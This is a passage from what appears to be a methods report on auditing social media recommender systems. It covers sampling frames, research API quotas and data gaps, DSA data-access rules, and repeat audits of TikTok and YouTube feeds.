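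The studies also define their outcomes differently. Chen and colleagues counted visits to particular channels, whereas Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured partisanship, and a video can be very partisan without being extremist. Chen and colleagues mention the 2019 changes as a possible reason for their result, so the earlier critics may have been right about YouTube as it was when they wrote.

The most serious objection to both reassuring studies is that earlier recommendations may have shaped the user histories they take as given. A counterfactual bot, for example, takes over everything a person has watched. If YouTube had recommended an extremist channel to someone in 2017 and they subscribed, a study in 2020 would count their later visits as their own choice. Gauthier and colleagues found this kind of lasting effect on X, and a comparison limited to people who already used the algorithmic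 feed would have missed it.

Small samples can also miss rare events. Even if none of the 1,181 Americans had moved from ordinary to extremist videos through recommendations, the rate among all users could still be as high as about 0.25%, by the 3/N rule. The evidence makes it unlikely that YouTube was leading large numbers of ordinary viewers to extremist channels in 2020. To find out whether it leads a small number there, researchers would have to record many more people, starting before they had watched any extremist videos.

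## Sampling frames and request quotas

An audit tests only a tiny part of what a platform contains, so its result depends on how the auditor chose that part. The sampling frame is the list of queries, posts or users from which the auditor draws the sample. Anything missing from this list cannot be selected, however large the sample.

### Building a frame

A few audits can start from a complete list, as Bonart and colleagues could with the members of the German parliament. But outsiders have no complete list of a platform's searches, posts or accounts, so auditors usually start from a few "seeds", such as search terms or channels, and collect whatever is connected to them. Efstratiou (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Return That*, notes that YouTube researchers often find channels through outside sources such as Reddit. Some extended their lists with videos that YouTube marked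 as related, until YouTube removed that function from its data interface in 2023.

Auditors who pick seeds by hand tend to choose the cases that worried them in the first place. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often health searches on a video platform return misleading videos, and the true figures are as follows:

| Type of search | Share of all health searches | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|
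| Everyday questions in English | 72% | 1% |
| Everyday questions in Slovak | 24% | 5% |
| Conspiracy phrases in English | 3% | 30% |
| Conspiracy phrases in Slovak | 1% | 50% |

An auditor who takes English conspiracy phrases from news reports will find that 30% of the results are misleading. Across all health searches, the rate is 0.72 × 1% + 0.24 × 5% + 0.03 × 30% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 3.3%. The 30% figure is correct for those phrases but is about nine times the rate for all health searches.

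A random sample of 400 searches would give a fair estimate of the overall rate, but only about four of them would be conspiracy phrases in Slovak. Auditors can avoid this by stratification, dividing the frame into groups (strata) and sampling each one separately. With 100 searches from each row of the table, the auditor can compare languages and topics. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor then has to weight each row's rate by its share of searches, as in the sum above, because the plain average of the four rates (21.5%) would count every row equally.

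Those shares are hard to find, though search histories donated by users can provide rough estimates. For posts, auditors can weight by view counts, which may change the result greatly. Suppose 20 of 1,000 videos are misleading and have 100,000 views each, while the other 980 have 1,000 views each. Misleading videos then make up 2% of the videos but 67% of the views.

Samples also need to be stratified by place and time. In *WhichTok?*, Jeon, Moy and colleagues (2026) asked TikTok's research interface for up to 50,000 of the newest videos matching the word "fyp" (short for "For You page"), and all the videos it returned dated from the same six minutes. Such a sample overrepresents countries where people are awake at that time. Audit studies as a whole also focus strongly on Western democracies and English-language content, according to a review cited by Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025)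 in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*.

To sample user accounts, auditors often follow links from one account to the next. *Algorithmic audits of AIs* (Le Merrer, 2024) describes an audit of Twitter's shadow bans in which a program collected each starting account's last 33 interactions, then did the same for the accounts it found. Restrictions were nearly five times as common around random accounts as around members of parliament, so the choice of starting accounts strongly affected the result. Following links also favours well-connected accounts. An account with 200 contacts is 20 times as likely to be at the end of a randomly chosen link as one with 10. Auditors can correct for this by weighting each account in inverse proportion to its number of contacts, but accounts without any contacts will never appear.

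### When a quota stretches the audit

A quota is the limit a platform sets on how many requests or records a researcher may take in a given time. A hypothetical auditor wants to run 20 queries in four languages every day, three times each to measure the noise floor. That takes 20 × 4 × 3 = 240 requests a day. The platform allows only 100 a day, so each round takes 2.4 days, and a month yields 12 complete rounds instead of 30.

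The delay can also create differences that do not exist. Suppose the four languages get equally good results, but a news event raises the share of misleading results from 5% on the first day to 8% on the second and 11% on the third. The auditor works through the languages one after another:

| Language | Requests on day 1 | Requests on day 2 | Requests on day 3 | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
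| English | 60 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| German | 40 | 20 | 0 | 6% |
| Polish | 0 | 60 | 0 | 8% |
| Slovak | 0 | 20 | 40 | 10% |

Slovak results appear twice as bad as English ones only because the auditor collected them last.

The auditor can avoid this by sending all 12 requests for a query together, which fits eight queries into a day. Every language then has the same mix of days, and all four come out at 7.4%. The queries are now spread across different days, so the auditor should assign them to days at random and avoid comparing one query with another. The auditor could also shrink the design to fit the quota. Sending each request only once takes 80 requests but leaves no measure of the noise floor. Keeping all the repeats for just eight queries takes 96, but the result then depends heavily on which eight the auditor picks.

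To run the full design properly, the auditor would have to ask the platform for four things:

- Enough requests per time window. The number needed is queries × conditions × repeats, within a period too short for the results to change much. An allowance of 7,200 requests a month works out at 240 a day, but it is useful only if the auditor may send 240 within an hour or so.
- Simultaneous calls. If the 12 requests for a query go out at different times, any change in between will look like noise or like an effect of language.
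- Stable parameters. If the company changes a default setting halfway through, the auditor may mistake the change for a finding. Le Merrer points out that theoretical work on auditing usually assumes that the model stays the same between queries.
- Complete results, or at least a count of what is missing and why. If the interface drops more Slovak results than English ones, extra requests will not repair the comparison.

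Quotas vary widely. In the table below, the YouTube figures come from Efstratiou. The TikTok and Meta figures come from Bekavac and Mayer's *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), which uses company documentation consulted in January 2026. The X figure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which cites X's developer pages.

| Interface | Standard limit | Date |
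|---|---|---|
| YouTube Data API | 10,000 units a day, enough for 100 searches; up to 500 videos per search | 2025 |
| TikTok Research API | 1,000 requests and 100,000 records a day; up to 100 records per request | January 2026 |
| Meta Content Library | 1,000 queries, 500,000 records and 500,000 comments in any seven days | January 2026 |
| X API, "Pro" tier | 1 million posts a month | June 2024 |

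YouTube's default quota equals the limit in the example. Efstratiou's study needed 4,032 searches for each round, which would have taken 40 days under that quota. YouTube gives approved researchers much higher quotas. The example's 240 daily requests would use up Meta's weekly allowance in just over four days but would fit easily within TikTok's. Meta's limit on comments is low for popular posts, since the ten most-discussed posts that Bekavac and Mayer collected had between 240,000 and 3.2 million comments each.

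These interfaces provide posts and statistics about them, but not personalised feeds. The Commission noted that researchers could not use X's interface to test how a user's actions change the timeline. Feed audits therefore still depend on test accounts or volunteers, and the interfaces are mainly useful for building sampling frames and looking up posts.

### Identical requests, different data

A research interface is a poor source for a sampling frame if it returns different posts each time. To test YouTube's, Efstratiou ran identical searches on six topics, including Brexit and the Higgs boson, every five days from February to April 2025. All the searches covered past events, so new uploads could not affect the results. Efstratiou compared the lists by their Jaccard similarity:

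similarity = number of videos in both lists / number of videos in either list

After 12 weeks, the similarity to the first list had fallen as low as 0.3, which for two lists of 500 videos means sharing about 230. But the number of videos hardly changed. For the 2014 football World Cup, it averaged 503 with a standard deviation of 22, so a researcher who checked only the totals would not have noticed that different videos were being listed.

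Efstratiou suspects that the results changed because the interface draws a sample of matching videos, with more from periods when interest in the topic was high. Deletions cannot explain the changes, because videos missing from earlier lists turned up in later ones. The limit on results cannot explain them either, since each search covered a single hour of uploads and none returned more than 31 videos. Searches for the Higgs boson, the topic with by far the fewest matching videos, gave the most stable results. Efstratiou therefore recommends splitting a search into narrow subtopics rather than short time periods, and retrieving videos by their ID wherever possible, since those requests gave reliable results.

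Some researchers merge the results of repeated searches. *Watching Popular Musicians Learn by Ear* (2024) did so after finding that dozens of videos disappeared from the results between searches only minutes apart.

Each search could return at most 200 videos, and the five merged searches produced 255. Efstratiou found that the interface returns shorter and better-liked videos more consistently, so merging searches lengthens the list without making it a random sample.

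In an early test, TikTok's Research API delivered at most 65% of 72,000 requested videos, according to *What we can learn from TikTok through its Research API* (2024). *TikTok's Research API* (2025) reports that it also gave wrong statistics and omitted videos that were still public, until TikTok apparently fixed the fault in September 2024. By then, researchers had used the data to study that year's European elections.

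Jeon and colleagues tested the interface again in August 2025, alongside two scraping tools, Pyktok and Apify. The interface returned 74% of the videos they requested by hashtag and 70% of those they requested by keyword, falling short mostly because long requests ran into TikTok's rate limits. With TikTok's setting for returning videos in random order, it delivered only about 10% of the target. Jeon and colleagues describe this as undocumented behaviour, but their design probably caused it. Their program stopped after the first page of up to 100 videos for each month, so 50 months could yield at most 5,000 of the 50,000 videos they wanted. A researcher who sent more requests for shorter periods might well get more, but could not verify that the selection was random.

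Apify, which collects what TikTok's website displays, found far fewer videos than the research interface for the same hashtags and keywords, and the two sets had no videos in common. The lack of overlap is unsurprising for "fyp", since the interface's list covered minutes and Apify's covered years. It is harder to explain for "#vaccine", where the interface's list covered about four months. Apify's videos also had many more views and likes. A sampling frame built from the research interface is therefore closer to what people upload, while one built from the website is closer to what TikTok chooses to display.

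The results for individual accounts are more worrying, because an account's 50 latest videos should be the same whichever tool collects them. The two scrapers' lists had a similarity of 0.71, but the research interface's lists had similarities of only 0.03 and 0.06 to theirs. The interface's lists overlapped with the scrapers' for only one of the four accounts, Donald Trump's. A delay in adding new videos may partly explain this, because Trump's latest video in the data was nine months old, while the other accounts posted constantly.

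### What users saw and researchers could not retrieve

Bekavac and Mayer compared two official research interfaces with actual feeds. One test account scrolled through Instagram's Explore feed from July to November 2024, and another through TikTok's For You feed in January and February 2025. Both mostly interacted with political posts. The researchers later searched for the same posts through the research interfaces and retrieved about 75% of those from TikTok and 50% of those from Instagram.

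Much of the TikTok gap probably consists of posts that were no longer on the platform. By 4 March 2025, 23.3% of the posts were offline, close to the 25% missing from the interface. This still matters for an audit because about 46% of the political posts had gone, compared with 21% of the others. In repeated checks, between 32.5% and 42% of the missing posts had already passed 100,000 views. An auditor who builds a frame weeks after an election will miss many posts that people saw at the time. The data cannot show how many of the missing posts TikTok removed and how many their authors deleted or made private.

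The Instagram figure is out of date. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49.35% of the posts in the feed came from smaller accounts. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The 100-follower threshold would exclude only 2.47% of the same posts. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, July 2026) repeats the 49.35% figure without mentioning how much the lower thresholds had reduced it.

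The research interfaces have other gaps. Instagram Stories vanish after 24 hours, before they would reach the research interface. View counts from TikTok's interface can be up to ten days old, so they are unreliable for weighting recent posts. The interfaces also leave out much of the information that platforms send to a user's browser. For one Instagram post, the browser received 236 fields and the research interface supplied 100. Judging by their names, some missing fields appear to record warnings, fact-checks or reduced distribution, which auditors of moderation would particularly want.

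Harpenau and colleagues write that researchers must either trust that an interface's data match what the platform displays or find a way to check, but checking uses up requests. Le Merrer reports that when an auditor compared answers from two sources using a fixed number of requests, the more accurately the auditor estimated a disparity, the harder it became to detect contradictions between the sources.

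### The right to data under the DSA

Article 40 of the DSA requires very large platforms to give researchers data for studying systemic risks in the EU. Researchers apply to the company for data that is publicly accessible on the platform, under Article 40(12), which has been in effect since 2023. For internal data, covered by Article 40(4), they apply through national regulators, who vet the applicants.

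The rules for internal data are in a delegated act, a supplementary regulation that the Commission published in July 2025 (European Commission, *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). This route fully opened in October 2025, and national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, 2026). Black-box auditors mainly need Article 40(12), which does not require researchers to belong to an institution or live in the EU (Marsh and Seiling, *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, 2026). Researchers must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data.

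In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for breaches of Article 40(12). Until the spring of 2023, Twitter had let thousands of academics retrieve up to 10 million posts a month for free. X cut this to one million and gave access to only 12 researchers between late August 2023 and early May 2024. Marsh and Seiling point out that anyone could buy the same access for $5,000 a month. The Commission also objected to X's narrow eligibility rules, its handling of applications and its ban on scraping. It dropped only the complaint about how long access lasted.

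In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised free access, faster decisions and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. It has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes, and an external audit will then assess them. The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, considered the plan insufficient. Bekavac and Palmieri note that X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them, and that it could still block scrapers by technical means. A repeatable audit would need enough requests within a short window, which a generous monthly total does not guarantee.

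In October 2025 the Commission also reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had breached Article 40(12), citing burdensome procedures and incomplete or unreliable data. Companies can contest such findings or offer commitments before a final decision. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made legally binding Meta's commitments on reporting illegal content and complaints about moderation (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The announcement does not mention researchers' access to data.

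### Collecting data without permission

Because the official interfaces cannot show what a feed recommends, many auditors scrape data or run test accounts without the platform's consent. In the X decision, the Commission called independent collection necessary for studying recommenders and for checking the quality of official data. According to Marsh and Seiling, the Commission also concluded that eligible researchers do not need to ask before scraping public data. A platform may still detect and block them, and they would then have to prove that they are eligible.

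In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues raised the concern that using test accounts might be a crime in the United States. That fear has eased since Sandvig challenged the computer-misuse law and a court ruled, in March 2020, that creating fictitious accounts on employment sites is not a crime. But Urman, Smirnov and Lasser (2024) explain in *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* that companies can still threaten to sue, and that researchers may be unable to afford a case they would win. AlgorithmWatch, for example, shut down a study of Instagram under the threat of legal action.

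A company may tolerate more than its written terms allow. Urman and colleagues describe a large platform that told one of them automated collection was fine but, on its lawyers' advice, refused to confirm this for a journal. Terms also change. TikTok's did not forbid non-commercial scraping in 2021, but by the end of 2022 they banned all automated collection. Universities' legal departments have little incentive to approve such work, so the risk often falls on individual researchers and is greatest for those on short contracts or visas.

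Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, writing mainly about French law, distinguish two kinds of audit. A "Bobby" audit checks for one specific violation, such as the flight search site's false claim about sorting. A "Sherlock" audit investigates more broadly how an algorithm works, often by building a simplified model of it from its answers. They consider Bobby audits better suited to prosecution and expect Sherlock audits to carry little weight in court. If neither the law nor the platform gives an auditor the right to audit, the auditor may face legal action whatever the audit finds.

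Anyone relying on an audit later needs a record of how the auditor obtained the data. Jeon and colleagues recommend documenting the tool, search terms, dates, settings, quotas, stopping rules and failed requests. Keeping the posts themselves may be harder, because TikTok requires users of its research interface to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything no longer available, and Meta sends researchers lists of posts to erase. An auditor who used TikTok's interface to document a harmful video may therefore have to delete the record once TikTok removes the video. A scraped copy would avoid that duty, but Marsh and Seiling report concerns that researchers who sign an interface's terms take on extra liability if they also scrape.

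## Repeat studies: why the same audit can give a different answer

Researchers can repeat an audit by running the original code on the original data, by running the same design with new accounts on the same day, or by running it months or years later. A different result means something different in each case:

| What researchers repeat | What has changed | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
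| The analysis, with the same data and code | Nothing | An error or an undocumented step in the original analysis |
| The design, on the same day | The accounts | Chance variation, or an unnoticed difference in how researchers set up the accounts |
| The design, at a later date | The accounts, the content and perhaps the algorithm | A real change on the platform, or either of the problems above |

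The terms for these repeats vary. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting the same result from the original data and code, and "replicability" for getting consistent results from new data. In *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the computing society ACM, an independent group reproduces a result with the original team's software and data, and replicates it with its own tools.

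A later repeat is hard to interpret unless researchers know how much results vary on a single day. Suppose an audit finds 10% misleading videos and a repeat two years later finds 13%, each with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. The margin for the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the 3-point rise could be due to chance.

### TikTok in 2021: following came first

Boeker and Urman (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, tested which user actions shape the For You feed. Between June and August 2021, pairs of new accounts opened TikTok's website at the same time. One account performed an action, such as following a creator, while its control only scrolled. Each pair went through about 20 sessions of roughly 90 or 150 videos. The researchers measured the share of videos that differed between the two feeds, and how quickly that share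 grew from session to session:

| What the active account did | Growth per session, 90-video sessions | Growth per session, all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42 points | 0.59 points |
| Liked videos | 0.82 points | 0.92 points |
| Varied its watch time | 0.75 points | 0.98 points |
| Followed creators | 2.03 points | 1.59 points |

Following had by far the largest effect, contrary to an earlier test by the *Wall Street Journal*. Whether likes or watch time had the second-largest effect depends on which sessions are included. The paper is inconsistent on this, with likes second in the abstract and watch time second in the results.

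Rerunning the analysis on the original data could settle some open questions. For example, the average for likes over all sessions (0.92) should lie between the averages for the short sessions (0.82) and the long ones (0.88), but it is higher than both. The gap between feeds also shrank regularly around weekends. Boeker and Urman attributed this to software releases and smoothed out the low values, but weekend content could have had the same effect. Someone with the data could check whether the ranking depends on the smoothing.

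### The repeat in 2025

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues reran the design in January and February 2025. The work took about nine person-months, and missing or outdated material accounted for much of that time. The code published in 2021 lacked a description of its database, which the team had to reconstruct, and the link to another TikTok audit's code no longer worked. TikTok had changed its website and changed it again during the study. About one video in four was now an advertisement, and one in twenty was a livestream. The team also had to replace some of the hashtags that defined the accounts' interests, because hardly anyone was still posting about the 2020 European football championship.

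The 2025 study also differed from the 2021 study in its design. Each account went through four sessions of 250 videos. Accounts that followed creators had followed one new creator in every other session in 2021, but followed five or ten in every session in 2025. The team also corrected a flaw in some of the old scenarios, where accounts had watched the videos of interest for less time than the other videos. These kinds of choices can affect the result. *Auditing the audits* varied the session length and number of friends of test accounts on a simulated Twitter-like platform, and concluded that audits need realistic settings.

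Mosnar and colleagues found that watch time now influenced the feed most, and following other accounts came second. Likes mattered only when the account liked videos that matched a set of interests. Watching a video four times had a strong effect, but watching it twice had little more effect than watching it once. Other results had hardly changed. Location still mattered a lot, and about 36% of videos matched an account's interests, within the 30% to 50% range from the other earlier audit.

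### Did identical accounts become less alike?

In 2021, two TikTok accounts that behaved identically had about 35% of their recommended videos in common. Mosnar and colleagues measured a similarity of about 10% in 2025 and concluded that TikTok's recommendations had become much more diverse.

These two figures are not comparable. The 35% is the share of videos that appeared in both feeds. The 10% is the average share of hashtags that two videos had in common, calculated over every possible pair with one video from each feed.

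That average is low even for identical feeds. Suppose two accounts see the same ten videos, and no two of the videos share a hashtag. The feeds overlap by 100%, but their average similarity is 10%, because only ten of the 100 pairs match a video with itself and score 100%, and the other 90 score zero. In the 2025 data, even the videos within a single account's feed had an average similarity of about 20%.

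The paper's analysis of location gives a second similarity figure, 25% to 38%, for accounts that were all in the United States and behaved alike. This is hard to reconcile with the 10% figure, so the apparent fall from 35% is not good evidence that feeds have become more diverse.

The choice of measure also affected the findings on location. The strict measure is the Jaccard similarity of two videos' hashtags. The lenient measure counts two videos as fully similar if they share a hashtag, or if a hashtag of one contains a hashtag of the other. A video tagged "cat", "pet" and "funny" and another tagged "cutecat" and "lol" have a strict similarity of 0% and a lenient similarity of 100%.

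By the strict measure, accounts in different countries were roughly a tenth as similar as accounts in the United States, except for the German one. By the lenient measure, the US accounts were 80% to 90% similar and most of the others about 65%, so location seemed far less important. But the strict measure treats a French cooking video and an English one as unrelated if their hashtags are in different languages, and the lenient one matches "cat" with "education". Counting the videos that appeared in both feeds, as in 2021, would have avoided both problems and allowed a direct comparison.

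### How firm is the new ranking?

Mosnar and colleagues ranked the actions by comparing each account's first 125 videos with its last 125, using the lenient measure. If an action shapes the feed, the active account's feed should become less similar to its control's.

| Action | Pairs of accounts in the design | Change in similarity to control | Change within active accounts' feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
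| Follow random creators | 2 | +1.50 points | −2.25 points |
| Like random videos | 1 | +9.06 points | 0.00 points |
| Like videos by topic or creator | 4 | +0.04 points | −0.86 points |
| Watch random videos longer | 4 | −2.06 points | −1.58 points |
| Watch videos on chosen topics longer | 5 | −1.35 points | −0.28 points |

Watch time came first because only longer watching made the feeds less similar to the controls'. By the measure in the last column, however, following had the largest effect. The result differed again when measured by views. The researchers expected personalised feeds to move from popular videos to niche ones. When accounts liked or followed at random, the average number of views fell by 67%, compared with 18% for their controls. When accounts watched random videos for longer, it fell by only 2%, compared with 38% for their controls.

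None of the rows has enough accounts to be conclusive. A permutation test on five pairs cannot reach the 5% significance level. The team ran 13 of the 17 scenarios only once. It repeated the other four with new accounts and found no significant differences, but with two pairs per scenario it could have detected only very large ones.

A more serious doubt comes from the accounts' data exports, which the researchers requested under the GDPR. The exports listed almost every video the accounts had watched, but for most accounts they contained no likes or follows. Exports from ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same gap, while actions in the phone app appeared as expected.

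If TikTok's algorithm ignored the missing likes and follows, the active accounts in those scenarios were practically duplicates of their controls. The 9-point change after random likes would then be an estimate of the noise floor, and it is more than four times the largest effect of watch time.

TikTok also banned 20 of the about 42 accounts in the design, five towards the end of the study and 15 after it. The later bans mostly hit accounts that had only watched videos, and the finding about watch time depends on those accounts. TikTok may already have suspected them and restricted them during the study. One possible cause was that some rented network addresses were outside the country the provider had stated.

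Following a creator through TikTok's website had a clear effect on the feed in 2021, but by 2025 TikTok apparently no longer recorded most follows made there. The 2025 data therefore do not establish that watch time has overtaken following. In the app, following a creator may still change the feed more than anything else.

### A changed algorithm or changed content?

Even a well-documented repeat can be hard to interpret. In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, for example, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) repeated part of a 2019 audit by Hussein and colleagues, who had published their topics, search queries, videos and labels. In both audits, test accounts watched videos that promoted conspiracy theories. The researchers then scored the recommendations from −1 (all debunk the theory) to +1 (all promote it). The second team expected lower scores because YouTube had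 promised to reduce misinformation.

In a preliminary test, identical accounts shared only about 70% of their recommendations. Tomlein and colleagues therefore ran ten accounts for each topic, instead of the single run used in the 2019 study. The average score hardly changed, from −0.07 to −0.04, but scores for some topics shifted greatly in opposite directions. Recommendations about the moon landing improved from −0.08 to −0.32, while those about vaccines worsened from −0.28 to about 0.

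The vaccine result may have little to do with YouTube's algorithm, because the COVID-19 pandemic began between the two audits and brought many new videos. The results for the "chemtrails" theory included a new Lana Del Rey song with the word in its title. The second team may also have labelled videos slightly differently from the first. When its members relabelled the old videos, they agreed more with each other (a kappa of 0.815) than with the original team (0.688).

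To separate the two causes, let R(a, c) be the share of misleading recommendations that algorithm a produces from the available content c. The total change between two audits is then

R(new, new) − R(old, old) = [R(new, new) − R(old, new)] + [R(old, new) − R(old, old)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new algorithm and the second is the effect of the new content. Both contain R(old, new), the result of running the old algorithm on today's content. Only the company can measure this result, and only if it has kept the old algorithm.

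Outsiders can use upload dates to get a rough idea of whether new content caused a change. Suppose 10 of 100 recommendations were misleading in the first audit and 15 of 100 in the second. In the second audit, 40 of the videos had been uploaded since the first, and 12 of those were misleading. Of the 60 older videos, 3 were misleading. The rate among older videos halved from 10% to 5%, so new content probably caused the overall rise. This is only a hint, because recommenders often favour recent videos and some of the old misleading ones may have disappeared. The comparison also requires the first team to have stored what its accounts saw.

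Published code is of limited help in explaining why a repeat audit gives a different answer. X released its 2025 update as a single change that added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195, so anyone can see which parts of the public code differ. But Bekavac and Mayer found that the release still contains code from 2023 that the current feed no longer uses. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

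### Tracking a system continuously

If auditors submit exactly the same inputs at regular intervals, a change in the answers cannot be due to different inputs. Dai and colleagues used this principle to monitor chatbots and OpenAI's moderation service. They chose 3,121 Wikipedia pages and fixed the version of each, so later edits could not alter the test. Their program submits the pages to the moderation service every week and to the chatbots every two weeks, and publishes the results on a website.

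Even with the same inputs, a repeat audit can give a different result if the measurement changes. The program recognises refusals by phrases that the team found in the first round, such as "I can't repeat", so a model that started refusing in other words would appear to refuse less often. In 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals in that round, the stated reason was the length of the text. From 15 August 2025, the team shortened texts refused for their length and tried again. This would lower the refusal rate even if the model stayed the same, so it cannot explain the rise in refusals of Israel-related text that month.

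Stored outputs can also help identify an old version of a system. OpenAI still offered an earlier moderation model without giving its date. Dai and colleagues ran it on texts for which an earlier study had recorded the outputs. The outputs matched, so the researchers could date the model to July 2024.

Auditors can run a panel of accounts continuously, since feeds have no equivalent of a frozen Wikipedia page. These accounts build up history, so their feeds would change even if the algorithm did not. Each month, the auditor should also start a few new accounts with the same instructions. If the old accounts' feeds change but each month's new accounts get feeds similar to those the previous month's new accounts got, the old accounts' history is the likelier cause. If the feeds of both old and new accounts change at once, the algorithm or the content has probably changed. To measure the noise,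 the auditor can clone each account, as in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*.

Long-running panels are expensive, partly because platforms keep changing their websites. *Model-based Algorithmic Auditing of Social Media AI Algorithms* (Srba, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) proposed describing audits in a form that does not depend on any one platform. KInIT, the Slovak institute behind the TikTok repeat study, has since built a system for TikTok and YouTube Shorts, documented in *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026). A scenario file lists the steps, such as searching for a topic and liking 25 matching videos. If TikTok moves the like button, programmers update the code that clicks it and leave the scenario unchanged. The system takes a screenshot every second, so researchers can later replay what an account was shown.

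This system depends on a commercial language model, GPT-4.1, to judge whether a video matches an account's interests. If OpenAI withdraws the model, a future team will have to use another, and its accounts may like different videos under the same instructions. KInIT publishes the decision for each video along with the model's labels, so others can at least test how often a replacement would have decided differently.

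### What to record and publish

An auditor who wants others to be able to repeat a study should publish:

- **Measures:** the formula and code for every outcome, including any cleaning or smoothing, and the results under at least one reasonable alternative.
- **Accounts:** the creation date, stated age and gender, language, device, browser version and network address of each account, with a check that the address really is in the intended country.
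- **Behaviour:** the exact rule for watching, skipping, liking and following, the watch time for each type of video, and the length of all pauses. If a model makes the decisions, this includes its version, the prompt and every decision.
- **Inputs:** all search terms, starting videos and hashtags, with the reason for choosing them and a note of any tied to a particular event.
- **Outputs:** every item shown, in order, with its ID, upload date, creator, text, view count and the time it appeared, plus screenshots where possible.
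- **Noise:** the results of duplicate accounts that ran at the same time, reported in the same measure as the main findings.
- **Registered actions:** a comparison between what each account did and what the platform's data export says it did.
- **Failures:** bans, login problems, interrupted sessions and excluded data, listed by group.
- **Labels:** the instructions, each labeller's answers and the error rates for each group.
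- **Software:** all code, the database structure and the versions of other programs it needs, in a permanent archive.
- **Gaps:** anything the law, privacy or a platform's terms prevent the team from publishing, and how other researchers can apply to see it.

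## From first lead to confirmed finding: outside tests checked with inside evidence

Repeating an audit can show whether its result holds up, but not what the company knew or how many people the problem reached. Answering those questions usually requires evidence from inside the company. In *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025) describe how successive studies of different kinds can turn a suspicion into a measured risk. Most of the team worked at the European Commission's research centre, although the views are their own. They collected 300 studies, selected 40 for full review and sorted the methods by purpose.

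### How a suspicion becomes a measurement

The sequence begins with a risk-uncovering study, which often starts by accident. For example, some users of the travel site Booking.com noticed that it seemed to inflate low review scores. They tested this by submitting varied scores, then used their reviews to alert other people. Such evidence may be only anecdotal, but journalists and campaign groups can follow it up with larger tests.

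A reverse-engineering study then tests which inputs the system responds to. Panigutti and colleagues give the example of Boeker and Urman's audit of how user actions shape TikTok's feed. After that, a risk-measuring study estimates how much the algorithm contributes to a particular problem, using a defined outcome, a baseline and controls for other causes. Hussein and colleagues' audit of conspiracy videos on YouTube is an example.

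Researchers may also examine the interface, because buttons and menus shape the feedback users give the algorithm. In 2016 Facebook added emoji reactions, including an angry face, to its like button. According to Meßmer and Degeling, Facebook gave these reactions five times the weight of a like. Critics blamed this weighting for spreading misinformation and violent content, and users received less problematic content after Facebook reversed it.

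Auditors who skip the reverse-engineering step can miss a real risk. For example, a feed might react strongly to rewatches but hardly at all to likes. An auditor whose test accounts like every sad video would then see normal feeds and might conclude there is no problem, even though people who rewatch sad videos get more and more of them.

Later evidence can also narrow a lead. For example, records from real users only partly supported the claim that YouTube draws ordinary viewers towards extremist videos.

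### Turning a legal risk into a number

The DSA describes risks in broad terms. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess risks such as harm to people's mental well-being, and to consider how their recommender systems influence those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Test accounts cannot measure "harm to mental well-being", so an auditor has to start with something more specific.

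Meßmer and Degeling suggest writing a risk scenario that names the people affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider consequence. In their example, the timeline's recommender shows a young adult in a personal crisis an excessive amount of content about self-harm, and mental health crises among young adults increase. One legal risk usually produces several scenarios, so auditors have to decide which to test first.

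An auditor can turn a scenario directly into an estimand. For a teenager who lingers on sad videos, the estimand could be the share of sad videos among the next 200 that such an account receives, minus the share for an account that spends the same time on every video. If the shares are 45% and 5%, the effect is 40 percentage points.

That number describes feeds, and says nothing yet about how many people have such feeds or what happens to them. A simple formula connects the steps:

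extra cases of harm = N × e × h

Here N is the number of users in the group, e is the share whose feeds reach the harmful level, and h is the increase in each exposed user's probability of harm.

| Step | Example | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sad videos | 45% after lingering, 5% otherwise | Test accounts |
| People exposed | 2% of 10 million teenage users, or 200,000 | Donated data or platform logs |
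| Harm done | Risk of a depressive episode rises from 10% to 11% | A randomised experiment or a long-term study |

With these figures, the feed would cause 10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2,000 extra cases. But if e could plausibly range from 1% to 4%, and h from 0.25 to 4 percentage points, the total could range from 250 to 16,000. If watching sad videos did no harm, there would be no extra cases, but the test accounts would still show a gap of 40 points.

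The last step, showing that sad videos cause low mood, is the hardest. People who are already depressed may seek out such videos, so a link between the two does not show which came first. Giving teenagers depressing feeds would be unethical, but a platform could introduce a protective feature to a randomly chosen group of users first and compare them with the rest.

### Outside tests of TikTok's "rabbit holes"

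The best-known test of this kind began with a July 2021 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which used hundreds of automated TikTok accounts, each programmed to spend longer on videos about certain topics. TikTok soon showed the accounts many more videos on those topics. One account, which lingered on videos about sadness and depression, got "a deluge of depressing content" after less than 30 minutes, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022). People now call a feed that narrows in this way a rabbit hole.

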